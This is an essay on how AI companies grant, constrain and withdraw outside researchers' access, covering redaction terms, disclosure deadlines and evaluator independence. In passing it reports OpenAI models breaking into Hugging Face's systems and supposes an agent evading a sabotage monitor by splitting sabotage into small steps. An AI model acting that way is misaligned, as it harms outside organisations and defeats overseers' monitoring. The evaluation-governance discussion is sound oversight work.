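Researchers who win access to an AI model may be held up by their own university. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, uses the term "authorization gap" for the gap between being awarded access and being permitted to use it. In *After the Award* (2026), she examined 15 access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. She excluded three whose deadlines had passed and two that offered general cloud computing, then coded the public terms of the other ten. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of the ten.

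Across the ten programmes, Lavinda found three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, far fewer than expected. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but the terms gave much less detail about what happened after an award. Six did not state how long access lasted, and seven had no measure of whether recipients used their access or what they achieved.

The true position is slightly worse, because Lavinda credited OpenAI's free accounts for academics with a measure of use based on the company's published figures, which cover how scientists in general use ChatGPT rather than the people who received the accounts. Only two programmes, at the University of Toronto and a Connecticut consortium, clearly asked for or reported information about their own recipients' use. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, but that number doesn't measure how many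 scientists are using them.

These findings come from two separate AI-assisted readings of each programme's terms. The readings agreed completely on duration and on which seven programmes had no measure of use or outcome. They agreed less on questions that required interpretation. One reading found no clear route from award to intended use in eight programmes and the other found none in nine, but their detailed answers matched for only five of the ten. Cohen's kappa was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The totals of eight and nine include unclear cases, so they don't show that this many programmes leave researchers unable to use their awards as intended. Both AI-assisted readings could also contain the same mistake, so even their complete agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working independently.

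Lavinda also followed one award, her own, which was a workspace with 25 seats on a plan for scientific teams. Her university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data, and what approval they would need. The system automatically created a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had sent her a decision, a question or the name of the person responsible.

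This single case shows that an award can stall in this way, but not how often it happens. Lavinda was the applicant, administered the workspace and wrote the study. The starting date comes from her own account, because her screenshots do not show it. Eighteen days is a fairly short time for a university to review a new supplier, although the university had still not replied when she published.

The delay can shorten a team's access even if the answer is yes. The team plan in Lavinda's sample lasts 365 days. If that year starts with the award and approval takes three months, the team loses a quarter of its access.

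### Checks on delivery

Before a host invites proposals, it should let one or two outside teams finish a small analysis of a sample of the real material, using the same interface and export process that the winners will use. For chatbot records, the sample would show whether any groups are too small to publish. For model internals, a short experiment would show whether useful results can get through the host's review. The host could then publish the sample's format and known gaps with the call, so that applicants propose studies the data can support. This would delay the call, but a delay at that stage would hold up far fewer people than one after the awards.

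The access agreement should give a delivery date for each item and a remedy if the host misses it. At a minimum, the host could extend the award by a day for each day of delay. An extension is useless if the host has retired the model, so in that case the researchers could receive access to its successor or payment for the staff they kept waiting. An intermediary could hold a deposit from the host to fund these remedies. The intermediary should also be required to announce missed dates automatically, so that its leaders don't have to choose between speaking up and staying on good terms with the host.

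Companies will reasonably object that a court or regulator may stop them from delivering. The agreement could excuse delays for legal reasons if the company explains the obstacle in writing. Social Science One's European committee asked platforms for this kind of written analysis.

Every dataset should come with a validation file that lets researchers test whether it is complete. For Facebook's link data, the file could have listed total American views of the 100 most popular links. A shortfall of close to half would have been obvious on the first day. Staff who did not prepare the dataset should calculate these totals from a separate system, because a total from the same faulty process would be wrong in the same way. Researchers should also compare the data with an outside source, such as Nielsen's sample, where one exists.

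For a model, the validation file could contain a fixed set of prompts and the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Researchers would run the prompts on the first day and again before each main experiment. A change in the probabilities larger than the system's normal variation would suggest that the host altered the model or its settings. Matching probabilities would not prove that the host supplied the right model to begin with, so researchers should also compare the model's answers with those of the public version, if there is one.

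Programmes should also report how many recipients start using their access and how long it takes them to start. Lavinda proposes both measures and counts only substantive use. Logging in once to look around should not qualify. By this standard, the first researchers Social Science One selected waited ten months for the fuller link data, although they could use other data sooner.

An average that covers only the teams that started leaves out the worst delays. Suppose 100 teams receive access, 40 start within 30 days, another 20 start by day 90 and the rest never do. The median time among teams that started is less than 30 days, but 60 of the 100 teams have not started by day 30. A programme should therefore report the share of all its awards that are in use after 30, 90 and 180 days.

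Lavinda also suggests recording whether the university has approved the work, whether the project is still active after 90 days and who is responsible for people the recipient adds. Universities could help by naming the person who decides on approval and giving an expected response time. The University of Maryland already lists the ways its staff can obtain Claude, including ones it does not support centrally.

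An AI company cannot make a university reply, but it can start the award's term when the researchers first use their access rather than on the day of the award. It can also publish its contract and security documents with the call, as Social Science One did with Facebook's contract in 2021. It would be better to ask finalists to start the approval process while reviewers make their last decisions than to require every applicant to get approval in advance, which would create a lot of pointless paperwork in a programme that rejects most of them.

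## Setting rules on confidentiality and publication

An access agreement also has to settle what researchers may publish. A host may want to hold back data that someone deserves the first chance to study, trade secrets, or findings that make it look bad. Astronomers and particle physicists routinely delay the release of data, and publicly funded X-ray laboratories let users keep results secret for a fee. None of these fields accepts a host suppressing a result because it is unwelcome.

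A loosely worded contract can blur these distinctions. If it lets a company remove any "non-public information" from a report, the company can use that right to protect a training method or to hide something embarrassing, and readers may not be able to tell which it did.

### A head start for the team with the idea

Astronomers normally get exclusive access to their own observations for 12 months on the Webb telescope and six months on Hubble. On both telescopes, there is normally no exclusive period for the largest programmes or for Treasury programmes, which astronomers design to produce data for many other projects. STScI (2026) expects Webb's Large and Treasury programmes from Cycle 5 to give everyone immediate access to more than 2,275 hours of data.

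The difference by size makes sense because a small project often addresses a single question, so whoever analyses the data first gets most of the credit. A large survey can support dozens of papers, and its team usually has enough people to compete for them.

In 2022, a White House push for open research led NASA to consider abolishing exclusive access to Webb data. Supporters argued that taxpayers had paid for the data and that science would move faster. The delay for other researchers can be longer than the exclusive period itself, because proposals are due once a year, around October. If a team's data arrive in November, a 12-month exclusive period ends just after the next deadline, and everyone else has to wait nearly two years to propose a follow-up.

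Opponents worried that large groups would beat small and junior teams to publication. Once STScI approves a project, anyone can read its abstract and see its targets. A large group with its software ready could download the data and publish within days, while the person who had the idea was still teaching classes or learning to use the instrument. A doctoral student could lose the main result of a thesis this way.

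Webb's first public data, released in July 2022 with no exclusive period, supported arguments on both sides. Astronomers posted papers on extremely distant galaxies within days. One candidate, CEERS-93316, seemed to date from about 250 million years after the Big Bang. The following spring, other astronomers measured its spectrum and found that it dated from about a billion years later. An unlucky combination of bright emission lines had made a nearer galaxy look like a distant one, so haste may not have caused the error. Open data also helped other astronomers decide quickly that the object was worth checking.

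Hubble's six months of exclusive access looks like a reasonable compromise for small teams. An AI programme could likewise give researchers who design a study of chatbot records six months of exclusive use of the dataset they requested, then open it to other approved teams. The period should end early if they publish, because a company may replace its model within six months. The rule is meant to protect the researchers who had the idea, so it doesn't justify an AI company delaying a report about itself.

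### What CERN releases, and when

In 2020, CERN and the main experiments on the Large Hadron Collider adopted a common open data policy that divides their data into four levels.

| Level | What it contains | When outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results and the numbers behind them | With the paper |
| 2 | Small, simplified samples for teaching | As the experiments prepare them |
| 3 | Reconstructed collisions, with the simulations and software needed to study them | Starting about five years after a period of data-taking ends, with everything due by the end of the experiment |
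| 4 | Raw signals from the detector | Not released |

The delay for Level 3 gives the people who built and ran the detector time to document the data and be the first to use it. Raw signals are so hard to interpret that even most members of the experiments don't work with them directly.

Outsiders have made good use of the collision data CMS released. In 2017, Jesse Thaler of MIT and four colleagues published the first independent research based on it. They studied jets, the sprays of particles that appear when a quark or gluon flies out of a collision, and confirmed a predicted pattern in how that quark or gluon splits. A later team searched for an unknown particle that decays into two muons. They found none, but by concentrating on fast-moving pairs, they set limits up to nine times tighter than those from a similar search that didn't. Thaler and others then used the data to trace how quarks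 and gluons turn into ordinary particles. CMS has since used the same kind of measurement to determine the strength of the strong force.

None of these papers overturned a CMS result, so the main benefit so far has been new methods rather than error detection. The work was also slow. Thaler's first team could not fully correct for the detector's distortions, because CMS members had not written down much of what they knew about how to do this.

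Five years is far too long for AI, since hardly anyone would still be using the model by then. The division into levels is more useful. A company could release the numbers behind an evaluation with the report, then a checked sample of transcripts a few months later. It could release most of the remaining transcripts when it retires the model, and keep the weights private.

### Paying to keep results secret

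Synchrotrons and neutron sources are large machines that reveal the structure of materials, from battery electrodes to proteins. At facilities funded by the US Department of Energy, researchers who win beam time pay nothing for it if they intend to publish their results, while users who want to keep their results secret pay the full cost. For example, a drug company that wants to see how a potential medicine binds to its target can buy beam time and keep its findings to itself, though it must still tell the facility about hazardous samples.

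Charging users who keep their results confidential means the public pays for research when it gets the results. The charge also makes users consider whether their secrets are worth protecting, which an AI company that can redact for free has little reason to do.

Companies could apply the same rule to research credits by giving them to people who will publish and charging everyone else the normal price. The rule is harder to apply to embedded evaluation because the host wants the secrecy, not the visiting researcher. A fee for each redaction would hardly deter a company that spends billions on computing. Limiting how the company may describe the work would be more useful. It can hire consultants at the market rate for confidential advice, but it should not then present their work to the public as an independent assessment.

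Some secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and a competitor could use a detailed training recipe. But such secrets lose value over time. A company could give a sealed, complete copy of each report to an independent body, which would publish it after a year unless the company justified each remaining redaction again.

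### What evaluators have agreed to

Companies used to have much more control over reports about unreleased models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said evaluators could freely publish independent tests of its released models. Results from testing before release were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed approval before publication. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards, where many of those results appeared.

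OpenAI's early access terms of December 2024 limit researchers to safety research and forbid them to use the model's outputs for training. The terms do not mention publication or redaction, so no clause protects a researcher's right to publish an embarrassing finding.

METR got better terms in spring 2026 from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could remove non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them. A serious weakness was that until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without the public ever knowing it had taken part. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected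 which redactions it challenged, and that it left out some unflattering claims it considered weakly supported and not very relevant.

By autumn, METR could tell readers more about redactions. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

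Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI in November limits the reasons for redaction. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

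The limit will be hard to enforce when a fact is both confidential and unfavourable. If Apollo finds that a monitor misses a third of the attempts to evade it, OpenAI can say it is withholding the figure to protect security details, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have withheld a better one. A fair test would be whether OpenAI has published the same kind of figure when the result was good.

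Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for some such rule, because employees can be mistaken and a quotation may identify the speaker. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an alarm went unanswered for two weeks. Apollo can check the story and publish it if it can read the alarm records, but if they fall outside the agreed scope, it needs OpenAI to confirm the company's own failure. Requiring attestation therefore does the least harm when evaluators have broad access to records. A deadline would also help. For example, silence after ten working days could count as a refusal.

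Transluce has editorial control over the report on its own OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". These grounds are broader than those in Apollo's terms. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the public has no other way to learn about those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could act on them, but readers will not know what it received.

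In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more than any of these agreements provide. Evaluators would publish their findings and evidence. A company could redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's earlier standard, as an example of the kind of terms it calls for. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to December 2025 and describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot with OpenAI. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare the terms behind different reports. But readers can't recover a redacted figure from a checklist, so the limits on redaction have to be in the contract.

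### When the key figure is missing

A dispute over one number shows how much confidentiality terms matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

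At 1.97 times the old speed, a year's research takes 6.1 months, which is practically the same as the six months it takes at twice the speed. But "less than two" could also mean 1.3 times, and then it takes more than nine months.

METR was able to publish the 1.97 figure. If a company had redacted it and the private estimates around it, the evaluator's terms would have determined what readers could still work out.

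| Terms | What a reader could still infer |
|---|---|
| Prior approval, as OpenAI described in 2025 | Possibly only the company's own "less than two". If the company refused approval, readers might not know that anyone had checked |
| METR with four companies, spring 2026 | That important evidence was missing, if METR judged it highly relevant. Nothing, if the company had quietly left |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | That the company had redacted something, and whether METR's finding depended on it. Also METR's view that "roughly two" was fairer, if the company left that in |
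| Apollo at OpenAI | How the missing figure weakens the conclusion, and that OpenAI had some reason besides dislike of the result. If the figure came from a conversation, whether OpenAI had refused to confirm it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the redaction meaningfully affected the conclusion, if the model had been released. No result at all for an internal-only model |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | The finding and the terms at first, and the figure itself when the redaction expired |

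Under METR's autumn terms, even "roughly two" could have counted as non-public information, because METR derived it from private figures. METR's freedom to publish its main conclusions therefore depended partly on Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic seems to have shown some, since METR published a disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

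Useful numbers also remained in METR's main assessment, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Readers can see from these figures that the estimate is uncertain and depends on the method.

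Readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted the redacted evidence as METR did. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so its redaction matters more than the redaction of a routine measurement would. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. They can't develop such methods if the evidence stays private and the public sees only the evaluators' judgement.

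Evaluators could restore some of the information lost to redaction by stating how confident they are with and without the redacted evidence. Suppose they are 90% sure of a conclusion after seeing everything, but would be only 60% sure from the published evidence. The redacted material then raised the odds of the conclusion sixfold, from 1.5:1 to 9:1. Readers who trust the evaluators can use the 90% figure, while sceptics can start from 60%. If an exact number is sensitive, it may still be safe to publish a range or to say that the number exceeds the company's threshold.

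### Deadlines for dangerous flaws

Researchers should wait briefly before publishing findings that would help attackers. In computer security, an established practice is to report a flaw privately to the software's maker and set a deadline for fixing it before publication, which keeps the maker from putting off the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days.

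An AI company can often respond to a flaw faster than an ordinary software maker because it runs the model on its own computers and customers have nothing to install. But its fix may be incomplete. A new filter might block one way of getting dangerous instructions from a model and miss a slightly reworded version. The same trick may also work on other companies' models, so the access agreement has to let evaluators warn those companies, which an ordinary confidentiality clause might forbid.

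OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish, and its November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". Ninety days from the evaluator's report would be a sensible maximum for most flaws, with seven days for one that someone is already exploiting. If the company plans to release the model sooner, it should have to fix the flaw first or disclose at launch that a serious one remains. At the deadline, evaluators should publish how serious the flaw is and whether the company has fixed it. Even after the deadline, they should withhold any working method for, say, getting the model to give instructions for a biological weapon.

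A publication delay should cover only the details an attacker could use. Suppose evaluators find that a monitor misses 30% of sabotage attempts, mostly when an AI agent splits the sabotage into small steps. They could publish the 30% figure immediately and withhold the method until the company has fixed the monitor. After the fix, the report should still give the original figure and the date of the fix. Otherwise the company could keep any embarrassing result from the public until it had fixed the problem.

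Victims outside the AI company cannot wait for any of these deadlines. If an evaluator discovers that a model has broken into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, that organisation needs to know the same day so that it can shut the intruder out and change its passwords. An access agreement should let the evaluator warn the victim if the AI company does not.

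## Keeping the research independent of the host

A host that never censors a report can still influence its findings by choosing the questions or preparing the data. The best record of how this happens comes from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. An outside observer spent three years following the collaboration between the academics and Meta, which owns both platforms.

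### The 2020 election study

Meta's own researchers had studied similar questions, but they needed academic partners for outsiders to take their findings seriously. King and Persily of Social Science One recommended two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who recruited colleagues from that organisation, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The project included 17 academics, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*.

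The academics took no money from Meta. They led every paper and had the final word on its design and conclusions. They registered their planned analyses before seeing any results, so that nobody could later choose an analysis for the answer it gave. To protect users' privacy, Meta's researchers ran the analyses on the raw data, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. Meta's researchers agreed not to show the company's executives any results until a few weeks before publication.

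Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They randomly assigned 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 consenting Instagram users either to keep their normal algorithm-ranked feed or to see the newest posts first for three months from late September 2020. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization and political knowledge, as measured by surveys, did not change significantly.

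Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as fully independent. Michael Wagner, the project's observer, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read its emails and drafts. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission" and the project should not be a model for others. He did find that Meta mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*.

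### A change to the algorithm

Facebook took emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, including changes to how its algorithm ranked posts. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these measures cut the proportion of misinformation in people's feeds by about a quarter. They objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for this. The comparison group had used an unusually strict version of the algorithm, so readers might wrongly conclude that the ordinary version protects people from misinformation.

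The effect could be large. In the experiment, Facebook's newest-first feed contained about 69% more material from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed. If the measures had cut that material in the algorithmic feed by a quarter throughout the experiment and left the newest-first feed unchanged, the difference without them would have been about 27% (1.69 × 0.75 = 1.27). The real distortion was probably smaller, because the election came about 40 days into a 90-day experiment.

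Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They had warned in the paper that the findings might have been different outside a heated election campaign or with other ranking systems. Meta had announced in November 2020 that it was temporarily demoting probable misinformation, which is evidence that it did not hide the change. *Science* published the experiment and later the critique, along with an editorial on why such context matters.

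None of the project's safeguards dealt with the possibility that Meta would change the product during the study. Registering an analysis in advance only stops researchers from changing their method. An AI company could likewise adjust a monitoring system while evaluators are testing it, perhaps for good reasons. The company should therefore give evaluators a dated log of every change to the system during their study, including emergency changes.

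### Choosing the questions and preparing the data

Meta let the academics test features it could already switch on or off, but not invent new ones that might reduce polarization, so they could not learn whether a feed better than the existing alternatives was possible.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers suggested finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first headlines then implied that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Wagner acknowledged an innocent explanation: experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. The cynical explanation, that Meta wanted favourable results published first, also fits poorly with one later paper. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* found that people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks took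 less part in politics, a result that does not embarrass Meta. Whatever the motive, an assistant professor who needed a slower paper for tenure had to wait.

Meta's control of the data caused a subtler problem. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else.

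AI evaluators face the same difficulty. According to Brinsa, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions during its assessment of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR got more access than it had expected, but Wagner's phrase still describes the arrangement well.

A company's summaries may also contain mistakes that favour it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the models, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions.

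Evaluators should therefore see the individual answers as well as the totals, and draw their own samples from the records. They should also ask the company to state in writing what other relevant records it holds. A question that broad might have uncovered the network data in time, whereas an honest employee could answer "no" to a narrower one.

### AEF-1 on conflicts of interest

Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, a company must not control the organisation or finances of the evaluator assessing it, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes these rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and argues that they leave wide gaps.

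| Tie | What AEF-1 covers | What Bak-Coleman thinks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Recent employees, former consultants and people with a job offer |
| Competitors | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | Control of the evaluator by a competitor, which the standard does not expressly forbid |
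| Family | Shares held directly by a spouse or dependant | Other relatives, friends and colleagues |
| Donors | No specific check | Donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies |
| Future access | No specific check | The wish to be invited back |

Bak-Coleman's best example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers such talks too, but a less careful evaluator could complete the checklist without mentioning them.

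He also describes two researchers with ties to OpenAI. One consulted for the company and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. The other left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding.

The competitor gap matters because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's training. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator funded by a rival could be too harsh rather than too lenient, and OpenAI would also worry about its secrets leaking.

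Other fields have stricter rules. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. A US rule, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Requirements for independent parties*, bars anyone who has worked for the regulated company in the 12 months before it hires the third party. American heart associations let a panelist with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

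A four-year ban would exclude many of the people who best understand how AI companies work. Evaluators could instead disclose any job or consulting work from the past four years, and not assess a former employer for a year after leaving. Anyone who starts discussing a job with the company being evaluated should leave the evaluation that day. Evaluators should also have to wait before joining a company they have assessed, not only before joining its competitors.

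Disclosure does much less to address the wish to be invited back, because every evaluator who hopes to assess the next model shares it. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In its May review, METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, and it received deeper access later in the year. But on both occasions METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how either side would behave if METR's finding threatened a major release.

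### Who should pay

Funding can influence research even when nobody sets out to cheat. In a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies were 34% more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. AI evaluation has no comparable body of evidence, but there is no obvious reason to think its researchers are immune.

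The 2020 academics avoided this problem by taking no pay from Meta, although Meta still paid for the study. Their universities paid their salaries and provided resources for research assistants and a public relations team. Wagner pointed out that experts in many other places could not afford to work without company pay.

METR relies on donations, but it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use significant amounts of free tokens (credit for using the companies' models) for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the companies' main product and worth millions of dollars. The objection is fair for general research and engineering, where free tokens work much like a grant. Tokens used to test a company's own model are closer to observing time on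 a telescope, which the host has to provide before anyone can study anything.

Donations can also compromise an evaluator's independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and regards advanced AI as a serious danger. Their influence could bias evaluations either way, since an investor might prefer a reassuring report and someone alarmed about AI might prefer a frightening one. After this first essay, people involved in the Forum's work pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which prompted his second. He also quotes a useful test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who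 knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally charges the market price for its work. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), payment can't depend on the result, Apollo takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation. This makes the relationship clear, but a firm that depends on fees still has an interest in being hired again.

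The US rule limits that dependence by capping the share of a third party's previous-year revenue that can come from the company it checks at a quarter. Accenture would pass easily even if Anthropic paid it $1 billion over five years, because $200 million a year is about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. A small nonprofit with one large client would fail. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial dealings with the company they evaluate. A test of revenue alone would favour large consultancies that have many other reasons to keep an AI company happy.

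Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund. If five companies contributed equally, one that was angry about a report could withdraw only a fifth of the money. However, the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, start the fund. Its members might disagree about one another's reports but all prefer lenient evaluators. A separate board should therefore choose the evaluators and assign them to companies.

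A compulsory fee would be safer still. The American board that oversees company auditors gets most of its money from fees that listed companies must pay by law, so an unhappy company can't stop contributing. Public money also pays for most telescopes, and METR already has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments can cut budgets for political reasons, so a mixture of fees and public grants looks better than relying on either alone. Neither would solve the problem of access, which Social Science One faced when it had money from eight foundations but no data.

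### When evaluators should step aside

Astronomers who review telescope proposals leave the room when the panel discusses a proposal from their own team, and they don't grade it. Similar rules cover proposals from close collaborators and direct competitors. These rules work for the Webb telescope because it has about 550 reviewers, and someone else on the panel nearly always knows the subject.

Gyges reports that METR has only about 35 employees. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. He concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent. That conclusion goes too far, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, but an organisation this small may struggle to find substitutes for all the staff who have close friends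 at the company it is evaluating.

Evaluators could borrow specialists from one another for these cases. Someone with a close personal tie could still explain a technical point, as the heart associations allow, but should not help decide the conclusion. One person stepping aside can't remove a conflict that the whole organisation shares, such as its need for tokens or future access.

### Two teams, one question

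Particle physicists deal with shared bias partly by doing the work twice. ATLAS and CMS searched for the Higgs boson separately, with differently designed detectors and different software. In their 2012 papers, ATLAS measured a mass of 126.0 GeV and CMS 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The gap is about what chance would produce. Each team had calculated that random variation in ordinary collisions would mimic its signal less than once in three million tries. That calculation can't rule out a badly calibrated instrument, but two different instruments are very unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

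AI evaluation could use the same method, because honest teams can disagree about the same evidence. Brinsa reports that METR put the speed-up on Anthropic's capabilities index at 1.9, but that other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed would have given figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's team was not unanimous. A second team that chose its assumptions without knowing METR's answer would have given readers a better idea of how far the result depended on judgement.

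The parallel with CERN is incomplete, because ATLAS and CMS each collect their own data, while two AI evaluators would probably receive theirs from the same company. If each team has a 70% chance of noticing a flaw, two teams working independently would both miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if the company omits the relevant records from what it provides, both will miss it, and so would a third or fourth team. The teams should therefore request records separately, and at least one should extract them directly from the company's systems.

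Two teams also take up more of the host's time, so this method is best reserved for findings that could decide whether a company releases a model. Each team should give its conclusion to an outside body before seeing the other's. The company could choose one team, but someone else should choose the second.

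## Protecting access from withdrawal and reprisal

A company may quickly cut off an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding. It can also end a study unintentionally by raising its prices or replacing a product. Social media researchers lost access in both ways between 2021 and 2024, and the companies cited privacy, cost and misuse.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook's public archive of political ads did not show how each advertiser had chosen its audience. To find out, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) built Ad Observer, a browser extension that about 16,000 volunteers used to share the ads they saw and their targeting information. Edelson (2021), in *Testimony of Laura Edelson*, told a congressional subcommittee that the extension had also exposed gaps in the archive, which was missing more than 100,000 ads.

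Facebook warned the team in summer 2020 that the extension would break its terms. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop, and on 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons, writing that the extension scraped data about users who had never installed it and that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order.

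Facebook cited its FTC consent decree as the legal reason for the shutdown. Two days later, Levine (2021), writing for the FTC in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, said that the decree allowed exceptions for good-faith research and that Facebook had already admitted the decree did not require the shutdown.

Facebook's privacy reason was also weak. The browser maker Mozilla had reviewed the extension twice, and its *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that the extension collected ads and targeting details but no personal posts or information about friends. Edelson said the "users" who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads Facebook treats as public. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* says that the extension did add to Facebook's legal risk, but so did every other outside use of its data.

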